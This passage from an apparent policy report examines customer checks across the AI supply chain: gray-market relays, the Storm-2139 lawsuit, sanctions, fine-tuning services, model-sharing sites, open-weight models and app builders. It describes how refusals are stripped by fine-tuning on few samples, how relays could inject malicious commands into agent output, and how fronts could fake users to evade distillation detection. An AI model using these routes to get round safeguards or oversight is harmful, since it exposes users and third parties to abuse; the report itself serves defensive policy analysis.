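A relay's customer can't easily tell which model has answered. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports a test of a Gemini model sold through a proxy, run by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. The proxy's model got 37% on a set of multiple-choice medical questions, while the Gemini model got 83.82% through Google's own API. Guessing would score 20% to 25%, depending on the number of options. One test of one model doesn't show how many relays cheat, but a gap of more than 46 points is hard to explain unless the proxy was supplying a different model or badly damaging the requests.

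Substitution makes the market's size harder to judge, since some of what shopfronts sell as Claude may come from another model. A company that wants to distil Claude could also end up training its model on a weaker model's answers. A large buyer can test samples before paying, but an individual programmer probably won't.

Relays can also keep everything that passes through them. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* says that proxy operators collect customers' requests and sell the logs as training data, though it warns that much of ChinaTalk's evidence is circumstantial and that some claims are unconfirmed. If it is right, a developer searching for coordinated accounts would miss part of the problem. Thousands of programmers might each use a relay for their own work, with their own wording and timing, while the operator saved the answers. A company could then buy those logs without ever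 prompting Claude itself.

Customers' confidential information is also at risk. CNAS cites a US House committee's finding that large relay operators send traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which must cooperate with the Chinese security services. Someone who pastes a client's source code into a relay therefore reveals it to an unknown reseller and possibly to the Chinese government.

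A relay that can read a model's answers can also change them. Many programmers now let models run commands on their computers, so a relay could install malicious software by inserting a single line. The model's developer would see only a normal request and answer. The developer could digitally sign each answer so that customers' software could detect altered text and substituted models. But signatures would help only customers who wanted to check, and would make relays that deliver the real model more attractive.

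### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that somebody was using stolen keys to get into customers' accounts for OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. That December it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, resold the access along with tools to bypass the models' safeguards, and buyers used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

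The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. When the court papers became public in January 2025, members began to blame one another, some by writing to Microsoft's lawyers. In February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had identified two more people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

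This case was easier than most for several reasons. Microsoft ran the models itself, so it had the records. The keys belonged to customers who had plainly not agreed to share them, and few people would defend what the buyers did with them. The group also relied on services that an American court could reach. According to CNAS, it sent its traffic through Cloudflare, an American company that carries data for many websites.

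Even so, about five months passed between the discovery and the lawsuit. A judgment from Virginia has little effect on a defendant in Iran, and a civil court can't imprison anyone. The lawsuit probably did more by taking away the website and turning the members against each other than by threatening damages.

CNAS argues that using false credentials may be wire fraud and may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Prosecutors would have a much weaker case against a relay that uses no stolen keys or forged identities and only breaches the developer's terms by sharing subscriptions it has paid for. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly and declined to criminalise every misuse of access that someone legitimately has.

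### Sanctions, blacklists and prosecution

The White House's science office adopted a general policy on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum, NSTM-4. The office found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. It promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold those responsible to account. In September, three US security agencies jointly warned companies about Chinese distillation, but neither the memorandum nor the warning punishes resellers.

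Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argue that the government already has the tools to act against relay operators. CNAS proposes using several at once. The Justice Department would ask countries that host relays to help find and prosecute the operators. FinCEN would warn banks about payments connected with relays. The Commerce Department would add relay operators to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Anyone selling them controlled American goods would then need a licence, and the department would refuse applications by default.

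The blacklist is weak against relays because they mainly buy answers from a model, which CNAS notes the Commerce Department doesn't treat as a controlled item. CNAS therefore wants the president to declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows restrictions on dealings with foreigners. The first sanctions would freeze the assets of resellers involved in known campaigns and forbid American companies to provide AI services to certain Chinese developers. If the distillation continued, the Treasury would freeze those developers' assets as well.

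H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, would put parts of this into statute. The State Department would regularly assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of the companies and people behind them. The committee that decides on Entity List additions would have to make a formal decision about each of them, and the president could freeze their assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April 2026, but it still had to pass the full House and the Senate, and in June CNAS was still urging Congress to enact it.

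Legal power may matter less than willingness to use it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an official panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) recounts that in July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese developers found to have built their models on "theft". Those developers have offices, investors and foreign customers, so they have much more to lose than a reseller with a rented server.

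Sanctions on a reseller would work mostly through lawful firms. OpenAI, AWS and every American hosting company would have a stronger reason to look for a relay operator's accounts once the Treasury had named it, because they could be liable even for serving it unknowingly. A sanctions list therefore imposes a kind of due diligence duty, limited to the people it names and with heavy penalties for mistakes.

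A similar campaign against fentanyl suppliers shows how much enforcement depends on intermediaries. Latham (2026), in *The Storefront Loophole*, found that three trading websites registered in the United States still carried advertisements from Chinese chemical companies that the US government had sanctioned or indicted, or whose own websites it had seized. The government has even less leverage over Taobao than over those trading websites, which probably have to obey American sanctions law.

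### New names and ordinary buyers

Critics reply that resellers can change faster than any blacklist. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that has studied spyware vendors, argues that restrictions on named entities do not adapt as corporate structures change. CNAS accepts that relay operators dissolve and start again under new names, so it wants hosts to check new firms for links to blacklisted ones.

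The effect of shutting down a relay depends on how often it happens. Suppose a relay makes a profit of $30,000 a month, and each shutdown costs it $8,000, made up of $5,000 for new accounts and a new name and $3,000 for three days' lost profit. If the authorities shut it down once a year, it loses about 2% of its annual profit of $360,000. If somebody shut it down every week, it would lose $416,000 a year, which is more than its profit, and it would have no reason to continue.

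A developer can act against the same seller every week, whereas a court can't, because the developer only has to recognise the relay's accounts and close them. Team Cymru has already given the addresses it found to the AI companies concerned. A developer could also buy access from relays as an ordinary customer, send each of them a distinctive prompt and see which accounts deliver it. This wouldn't identify the operator, but closing those accounts would make the operator keep paying for new ones. Relays would respond by spreading requests over more accounts and raising their prices, and the higher prices would be the main benefit. Prosecution is better kept for the largest account merchants and key thieves, particularly those in countries that cooperate, since many relays depend on the same suppliers.

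The other objection is that most of the buyers, by Lenhard's account, are individual Chinese programmers, small start-ups and medium-sized software companies looking for a low price, along with some larger firms engaged in distillation. Lenhard drew on forums and price lists and did not survey customers, so the proportions are unknown. But the description is plausible, since far more people want help with code than want to train a model.

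A country ban is meant to exclude those programmers even though they are harmless, but their harmlessness matters a great deal when the aim is to prevent distillation. They fund the relays, and their requests hide the distillation campaigns that use them and may also supply the logs that distillers buy. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* argues that restrictions can harm legitimate developers while failing to stop determined ones, and that companies wanting to sell American models in China should come to terms with the developers.

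An authorised seller in China that checked its customers and limited their use would draw many ordinary buyers away from the relays, and distillation campaigns would be easier to spot in the relays' remaining traffic. Anthropic would have to lift part of its ban and trust a company that Chinese law can compel to share data. The seller would also struggle to compete with relays that charge 5% of the official price. But as long as the ban covers every programmer in China, relays will have many paying customers who have no interest in copying a model.

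## Fine-tuning services and downloadable models

Someone who buys Claude through a relay still gets a model that refuses some requests. Fine-tuning can remove those refusals because it changes the model itself. The customer supplies example requests with the answers it wants, and further training adjusts the model's parameters until it tends to answer that way. For example, a law firm might tune a model to draft contracts in the firm's style.

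Developers use much the same training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, so more training can weaken those refusals. Even if a firm checks a customer carefully before selling it a model with working safeguards, the customer may end up using a model without them.

### How easily tuning weakens refusals

Removing a model's refusals through fine-tuning takes very little data. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) tested 16 models, including two versions of Google's Gemini and one of OpenAI's GPT models, and found that training on harmless samples can remove refusals. A service that only searches the training data for dangerous material would have no reason to reject such a job. A customer who uses harmful samples needs even fewer. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, tests it against training on just ten harmful samples, so limiting the amount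 of data wouldn't help either.

Customers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) measures this by tuning a small model on 2,000 school maths problems and then giving it 420 harmful prompts and 350 harmless ones. The harmless prompts are needed because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. Another AI model judges the answers because searching for typical refusal phrases misses some of the tuned models' refusals. A tuning service could run a similar test on every finished model before a customer uses it.

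A model that has lost its refusals will answer more questions about, say, attacking a power grid, but it hasn't learned anything dangerous, so its answers are still limited by the knowledge and skills it already had. Screening therefore matters most for fine-tuning the most capable models.

### Who can check the customer, the data and the result

When a customer tunes a closed model through its developer, the developer keeps the parameters and sells the customer access to the tuned version. The developer can check the customer, read the training data, test the tuned model and monitor its use. According to *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025), OpenAI reviews the data, rejects the whole job if it flags a single sample, and audits the model after training.

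That rule could block legitimate work, because a company that wants to train a model to recognise abusive messages has to show it abusive messages. A developer could make exceptions for verified customers, as it already does for cyber and biology work. But verifying the customer can't replace testing the model. If an app builder tunes a model and puts it in an app with 50,000 users, all of them get the weakened version, even though the developer has verified only the builder.

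Other companies fine-tune open-weight models for customers on their own machines. They can also vet the customer and read the training data, but the customer can usually download the finished model and stop using the service. These companies have less reason than OpenAI to look for problems, because they didn't make the model and the public probably won't blame them for what it does.

Finally, customers can tune an open-weight model themselves. If they rent the chips, the compute provider can check only the customer, and if they own the chips, nobody can check anything.

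| Route | Who can check the customer | Who can check the data | Who can check the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, through its developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, before and during use |
| Open-weight model, on a hosted service | The service | The service | The service, until the customer downloads it |
| Open-weight model, on rented chips | The compute provider | Only the customer | Only the customer |
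| Open-weight model, on the customer's own chips | Nobody | Only the customer | Only the customer |

It is easy to move down this table. The small model in the maths experiment has 3 billion parameters. If each problem and its solution came to 300 tokens, the training took about 6 × 3 billion parameters × 600,000 tokens, or roughly 10^16 operations. One H100 could do that in less than half a minute at 40% utilisation. A strict duty on hosted tuning services would therefore mostly inconvenience customers who lack the skill to fine-tune a model themselves, and a person planning a serious cyberattack probably has that skill.

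A due diligence duty makes more sense when the fine-tuning service also runs the tuned model for the customer's users. The service is then a managed model platform that sees the users' requests, and the customer would need a lot of hardware to replace it.

### The EU's one-third guideline

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. In its guidelines on such models, the European Commission (2025) says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under its indicative criterion for such a change, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

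Suppose the original developer used 3 × 10^25 operations. The threshold is then 1 × 10^25. Now suppose a company takes this model, which uses 100 billion parameters per token, and trains it on 10,000 harmful examples of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens in total:

6 × 100 billion × 5 million = 3 × 10^18 operations

This job would use about one three-millionth of the threshold, and eight H100s could finish it in roughly a quarter of an hour. The company would have to train the model on about 17 trillion tokens to become a provider. Even fine-tuning DeepSeek's V3 on everything that the three distillation campaigns took from Claude would use less than a tenth of the threshold for V3.

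If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computing the original training took, the Commission uses fixed thresholds instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23. In the example, a company that couldn't determine the original figure would face a threshold a third as high as one that could.

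The Commission chose a proportion partly because a fixed figure would have treated people who modify large models more harshly, since training a large model on a given set of examples takes more computing power than training a small one. A modification that uses a third of the original computing power has also probably changed what the model can do in ways the original developer couldn't foresee. Computing power is a reasonable measure of new capabilities, but a poor measure of lost safeguards, because removing them takes hardly any.

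The wording could be read more strictly. The one-third figure is only "indicative", and someone could argue that removing a very capable model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing it takes. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", when they pass one third. It adds that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

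Anyone who crossed the threshold would have to document the modification and the data used for it. If the original model posed systemic risk, they would also have to notify the Commission, assess the new version's risks and reduce them. These duties don't directly require them to check their customers.

The guidelines are more useful on tuning through an API. The Commission considers who controls the parameters when deciding whether the developer or the customer has modified a model. OpenAI keeps control of them when a customer tunes one of its closed models, so it may remain responsible for the result. The legal duty would then fall on the company that can already read the data and test the model.

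### Sites that distribute models

Most people who want an open-weight model get it from a model-sharing site. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted over 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model on such a site is the developer who uploaded it, not the site.

Hugging Face lets owners gate their models, so that people have to request access before downloading them. Microsoft's vaidyas (2026), in *Unlocking Hugging Face Gated Models in Microsoft Foundry*, stresses that the owner sets the limits on access. An owner can ask for contact details and acceptance of a licence, or exclude regions. CharlieBoyer's *gated*, a test page by a Hugging Face employee, includes a setting that disallows users in the EU. But a gate only works until one approved person uploads a copy somewhere else.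 Once people have downloaded a model, the owner can't monitor what they do with it or take it back.

Hugging Face requires people who upload models to take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that someone uses them to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026). It also reserves the right to moderate other content as the technology changes. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models in July whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Hugging Face took down one that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others were still on the site in November.

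It is hard to tell how much danger the 6,500 tagged models pose, because many may be small or out of date, and people also use such models for fiction and security research. But the tags make them very easy for anyone to find, including moderators. A site could start with tagged versions of the most capable models, which are presumably a small fraction of the total.

Hugging Face also offers "Spaces", small apps that let anyone use a model in a web browser. Its own machines often run the model, so it does more than store files. Bouchaud and Semenzin, of the European non-profit AI Forensics, had a language model read the source code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% had any check on their outputs, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. When the researchers asked the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces to undress a person in an AI-generated photograph,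 seven did so.

They then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but never produced an image. Of the 1,081 requests they received in a week, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. One week on a few unfamiliar Spaces may not be typical of the whole site, but the Spaces did not advertise sexual content, so the researchers had done little to attract such requests.

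Governments reacted quickly to the findings. France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Commission was examining the findings by 30 July. The same day, US Senator Margaret Hassan sent Hugging Face a letter asking how it reviewed Spaces and how many it had removed (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

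According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face had reportedly called it technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole site. A week after the letter, AI Forensics announced a tool that automatically tests whether an app can produce such images, and had run it on Spaces. The tool is only a prototype, and AI Forensics is campaigning for this kind of moderation. But the approach avoids much of the difficulty Hugging Face described, because the site would test each app once, and again when it changed, without reading what users type. It would also intrude less on users' privacy than identity checks.

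An amendment to the EU's AI Act bans AI systems made to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that lack reasonable safeguards against creating such material. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for compliance. If regulators treat a Hugging Face Space as the guidelines treat an uploaded model, the duty to comply will fall on whoever made the Space. That person may be an anonymous hobbyist, who would be much harder to find and fine than Hugging Face.

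### What happened when payment firms intervened

Payment firms forced a different model-sharing site, Civitai, to act within weeks. Civitai hosts image models and sells credits for generating pictures, and some of its users made pornography of real people without their consent. In May 2025 it lost its card processor and had to stop taking card payments, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site banned all models designed to imitate real people the same month, citing new laws and pressure from payment firms.

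Civitai announced the ban before removing the models, and its users organised on the chat service Discord to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* documents that they had re-uploaded thousands to a rival site by July. This is unusually direct evidence of displacement in AI. It shows that the models survived, but not that as many people kept using them, since people who had used them on Civitai now had to know where to look and perhaps how to run them.

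Pressure from payment firms can also lead sites to restrict lawful material. Tensor.Art, a similar site, temporarily restricted everything related to pornography or real celebrities under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. A user who objected would have had to complain to Tensor.Art about a decision that a payment company had in effect made. This pressure works best on businesses like Civitai, because a site that charges nothing for downloads doesn't need a card processor for them.

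### If anyone can download a capable model

Critics can use this to argue against customer due diligence for AI as a whole. If anyone can download a capable model, remove its refusals in an afternoon and run it at home, the most dangerous users don't need to become anyone's customers. Screening would then burden honest users of closed models, while the people it was meant to stop used open-weight ones.

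Recent work strengthens this objection. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to study security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, which many criminals could afford.

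One reply is that screening still controls access to the best models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures the lag of open-weight models as the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released it a month earlier, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

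The gap shows little sign of disappearing soon. In June, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend on a similar index and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin didn't believe the forecast, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. Raschka later found a gap of three months for that same day, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about four months.

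For misuse, the gap between open-weight and closed models in hacking ability matters more than the gap in general ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. These figures compare models the public can use, and developers may have had stronger ones in private for longer.

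Attackers may not need the best model. Once an open-weight model is good enough for a particular attack, screening the customers of closed models can't prevent that attack. Screening therefore only protects against attacks that require capabilities closed models have gained in the last few months and open-weight models still lack.

A delay of a few months before open-weight models catch up with closed ones can be valuable if defenders use it. Suppose a new closed model can find a certain kind of software flaw, and vetted security teams use it to fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month. If an open-weight model catches up after five months, 44 of every 100 flaws are left for attackers, compared with 61 if it catches up after three. The delay achieves much less if only a few defenders get access or if users are slow to install the fixes. It is also less valuable in biology, where developing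 and stockpiling a vaccine takes longer than five months and there is no equivalent of a security update.

Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, doubts that the delay prevents a catastrophe. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) repeated an earlier argument that GLM-5.3 had reached the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April, and that little had visibly changed. Lambert argued that an open release of Mythos would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, Lambert largely stood by this view but admitted to being nervous and wasn't sure that "fine" was the right word.

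If Lambert is right, open-weight models are less alarming, but so are closed models of the same ability, which leaves less reason to screen their customers. If Lambert is wrong, a delay of several months matters a lot. The argument for screening therefore depends on new capabilities being so dangerous that it matters who gets them first, which is more plausible for some capabilities than for others.

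**Large-scale use still needs hosts.** Most people who use big open-weight models don't run them at home. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts such models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Fireworks has customer, billing and server records, so it could look for a fraud operation that sends millions of messages. This argument is much weaker for a small group that needs only one rented server.

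Open-weight models also matter less for the other aims of due diligence. A company that wants to distil Claude needs Claude's own answers, not those of an open-weight model such as Kimi. If distillation helps companies like Moonshot catch up, preventing it would also lengthen the delay that makes screening for misuse worthwhile. A ban on sales to Chinese companies can't keep capable models from them, since some of them make the leading open-weight models, but it can deny them closed models, which are still ahead.

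### The decision to publish

Governments could try to close this route by banning open-weight models, but Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Mozilla favours open models, but its examples show what people could lose under a broad ban. In East Africa, farmers without a phone signal can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone. Such a small model poses none of the risks that worry governments, so any restriction should depend on what a model can do.

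Developers of the most capable open-weight models have to check them before release, because they may never learn who downloads them. EU law already points in this direction. It exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, arguing that safeguards make such a model safe also doesn't free its developer from the duty to assess and reduce that risk. A developer that tests only the version that refuses dangerous requests will learn little about what it is about to publish. It should also remove the refusals and measure what the model can do without them, since somebody will probably upload such a version within days of release.

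## App builders

App builders seem the natural choice to carry out customer checks because they are the only ones in the chain who deal directly with end users. But they range from hospitals with thousands of staff to a student who has added a chat window to a website, and a check that costs a hospital almost nothing could force the student to shut the site down.

### What an app builder can do

App builders can often judge a request better than anyone upstream because they decided what the product is for. A question about lethal doses of insulin is routine in an app for diabetes nurses but alarming in one that writes wedding speeches. However, a builder sees only its own traffic, so it would probably miss a distillation campaign.

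A builder can close one user's account without affecting the others. It can also limit what the product can be used for. OpenAI advises builders to limit how much text users can enter and, where possible, to replace free typing with a menu. A recipe app that accepts only a list of ingredients is of little use to a hacker, even one who signed up under a false name.

The builder's incentives are mixed because the harm its users do falls mostly on other people, as with a router, but its contract with the developer makes it pay for some of that harm. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the builder to defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims over users' breaches of the usage policy and pay any resulting judgment. The usual limit on damages, a year's fees, doesn't apply. A two-person company couldn't pay a large judgment anyway, so it probably worries more about losing access to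 the model.

Due diligence by app builders is the easiest to evade. Someone refused by one app can try thousands of others, or open a developer account and become an app builder.

Cost is the other difficulty. Suppose an identity check costs $1.50 and a free app has 20,000 users and earns $3,000 a month from advertising. Checking everyone would cost $30,000, or ten months' revenue, and many users would leave rather than show their passports.

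### A hospital, a chatbot and a thin app

A hospital that builds a tool for its own staff knows them better than an AI company could. It has checked their professional licences and can discipline them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) note that administrators of its healthcare workspaces may be able to add, remove and suspend users. The AI developer therefore needs to verify the hospital but can leave it to vet its own staff. The main weakness of this arrangement is that when staff share a login on a ward computer, the hospital can't tell who typed a request.

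Developers' rules for medical products mostly concern how people use the AI's answers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires that a qualified person review a diagnosis or treatment recommendation before a patient receives it, and that the patient be told about the AI. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid clinical use.

Due diligence is harder for the builder of a general chatbot open to anyone. The builder can read the conversations but can't compare them with an expected purpose, because people use the product for all kinds of things. It is in much the same position as a developer, but it has fewer staff and sees less of the traffic. It may know only a user's email address.

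A thin app sells access to a well-known model and passes requests on almost unchanged, so it is in effect a router. It would also be a convenient front. A company that Anthropic refuses to serve because of its ownership could have a British acquaintance register a firm, put up a simple web page and send the company's requests through the firm as if they came from the public.

### Where an app becomes a reseller

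Developers already separate apps from resellers in their contracts. Anthropic forbids resale without its approval and bans services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement barred customers from reselling access to their accounts and from trading API keys. Google forbids offering third parties a product that "functions substantially the same as the APIs". Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) also banned using Gemini to power another API, but the 2026 version dropped that sentence.

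Google's wording is the best starting point for a law because it depends on what customers can do with the product, not on what the seller calls it. However, it is too vague to enforce as written. A more precise rule would treat a company as a reseller if its customers can connect their own software to the model through the company's product and use the model for nearly any task.

| Product | Can customers connect their own software? | Can they use it for nearly any task? | Status |
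|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's internal tool | No | No | App |
| General chatbot | No | Yes | App |
| Translation service with an API | Yes | No | App |
| Thin app that issues keys to its customers | Yes | Yes | Reseller |

An API connection matters because it lets a customer serve its own users, which adds another layer of customers, and send thousands of requests an hour unattended. Someone typing into a chat window doesn't normally do either of these things.

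Coding assistants are a harder case, since they can work for hours unattended and return the model's code largely unchanged. Under this rule, an assistant that runs only inside the builder's own program is an app. If the builder also sells keys that work in other software, the builder is a reseller for that part of its business.

A seller might try to avoid due diligence duties by calling its product a translation service while letting customers ask for anything. A regulator could catch this by buying access and sending a hundred varied requests, a few for translations and the rest for code, legal drafting or chemistry. If most of the answers resemble the model's own, the seller has mislabeled its product. The builder of a thin app could also stop issuing API keys and let customers automate its chat window with a script. A builder that sells a plan for 100,000 messages a day knows that the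 messages are automated, so the law should treat such a plan as a connection too.

The rule has one gap that better drafting won't fix. A website that sells chats with Claude to people in Shanghai counts as an app, although it gets around Anthropic's country ban as effectively as a relay does. Country and ownership bans therefore have to apply to both apps and resellers, as Anthropic's already do. The line between them should determine only which companies have the heavier duties of a router, such as audits and answering a host's questions about particular customers.

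### What developers ask of app builders

No major developer's general terms require an app builder to verify its users' identities. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that builders require people to sign up, keep a user ID with each request and warn or suspend repeat offenders. It leaves builders to decide whether to pass these IDs to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* asks builders to link every upload to a user.

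OpenAI's version of the user ID is the "safety identifier", a label that the builder attaches to each request and keeps the same for each user. OpenAI recommends it but doesn't require it. Builders are supposed to make the label by hashing an email address, username or internal account number. An email address is the worst choice for privacy, because anyone who has the address and knows the method can compute the same label and look for it. Gateways can also carry these labels. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes passing them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

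The label makes the most difference when a user breaks the rules. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If they continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. An app with 50,000 users could therefore stop working because of one user's requests.

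If the builder sends labels that identify its users, OpenAI can act against an individual user. It may hold back an answer while it runs more checks, and it blocks the user's label if it is highly confident of a violation. For cyber models, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* promises human review and warnings before such a suspension, and an appeal for customers who can't wait out the seven-day limit on their access.

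Users can get around these blocks. OpenAI lets builders label logged-out visitors by session, so a blocked visitor may only have to start a new session. A logged-in user can open another account unless the builder prevents it, as OpenAI asks builders to do. OpenAI also can't currently lift a block on a label in the GPT-5 system, so a builder would have to issue a new label to restore a wrongly blocked customer. A dishonest builder would do the same for a customer who was rightly blocked.

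The labels are useless against a builder that is itself a front. A front that wants to send 2 million requests to copy a model can invent 5,000 users and assign each 400 requests, fewer than the average of 690 per account in the campaigns that Anthropic caught. Anthropic or OpenAI would have to check whether the users exist. A real app has customer payments, reviews and requests that vary with the time of day, and a model developer could ask for some of this evidence before raising an account's usage limit.

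Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* tells builders that they are "best positioned to address risks specific to your deployment". That is true of risks that come from the product's design and its users. The claim is also convenient for Anthropic, which would otherwise have to do more itself, and a small builder has little power to negotiate.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

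The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role, and one company can have several roles. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal purposes. A distributor makes a system available without being its provider or importer.

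A company that builds a chatbot on Claude and sells it under its own brand is the provider of the chatbot, while Anthropic remains the provider of the model. A hospital that buys a finished tool is a deployer, but a hospital that builds one for its own staff is usually both provider and deployer. A patient who uses a chatbot at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

The Act's heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. Article 25 can make a distributor, deployer or other company the provider of such a system in three situations:

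- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

If a hospital buys a general assistant for writing letters and starts using it to decide which emergency patients to see first, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because emergency triage is on the Act's high-risk list. This applies even if the hospital doesn't alter the software, whereas the European Commission's guideline on modified models depends mainly on computing power.

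The original provider must then cooperate with the new one, supplying the information and reasonable technical access it needs to comply. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Component suppliers must also agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on what information and help they will give. Separately, since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. Deployers also give providers information when they report serious incidents.

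All of this information concerns the system. Deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Those logs may show which account made a request, but nobody has to verify who holds the account, as a know-your-customer check would require. These duties also don't require a company to pass users' names up the chain.

Most of the high-risk rules also do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, follow in 2028. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the amendment's bans on abusive sexual imagery took effect on 2 December 2026.

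### Apps that make sexual images of real people

The best evidence so far on enforcement against apps comes from "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025 ten of them had gone offline or become inaccessible in California, and one company had settled for $100,000.

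The market survived the lawsuit. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, examined 85 nudify sites and found that they averaged a combined 18.5 million visitors a month. Without a comparable count from before the lawsuit, nobody can tell how many of those visitors had moved from other sites. A rule that apps must make people log in would have changed little at most of the 85 sites, since 54 of them used Google's sign-in system and the operators wanted these users.

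In November 2025 the British regulator Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudify site, £50,000 for breaching its duty to keep children out with age checks. By then the company had blocked visitors with British IP addresses, though such a block is easy to evade.

Blocking sexualised images of real people protects victims better than identifying users, because an identity record mainly helps with punishment afterwards. In January 2026, after people had used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs, the social network X limited Grok's image tool on its platform to paying subscribers, whose payment details X holds. The British government objected that this turned unlawful image-making into a premium service. Within a week, X announced that it would stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing,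 no matter which user asked.

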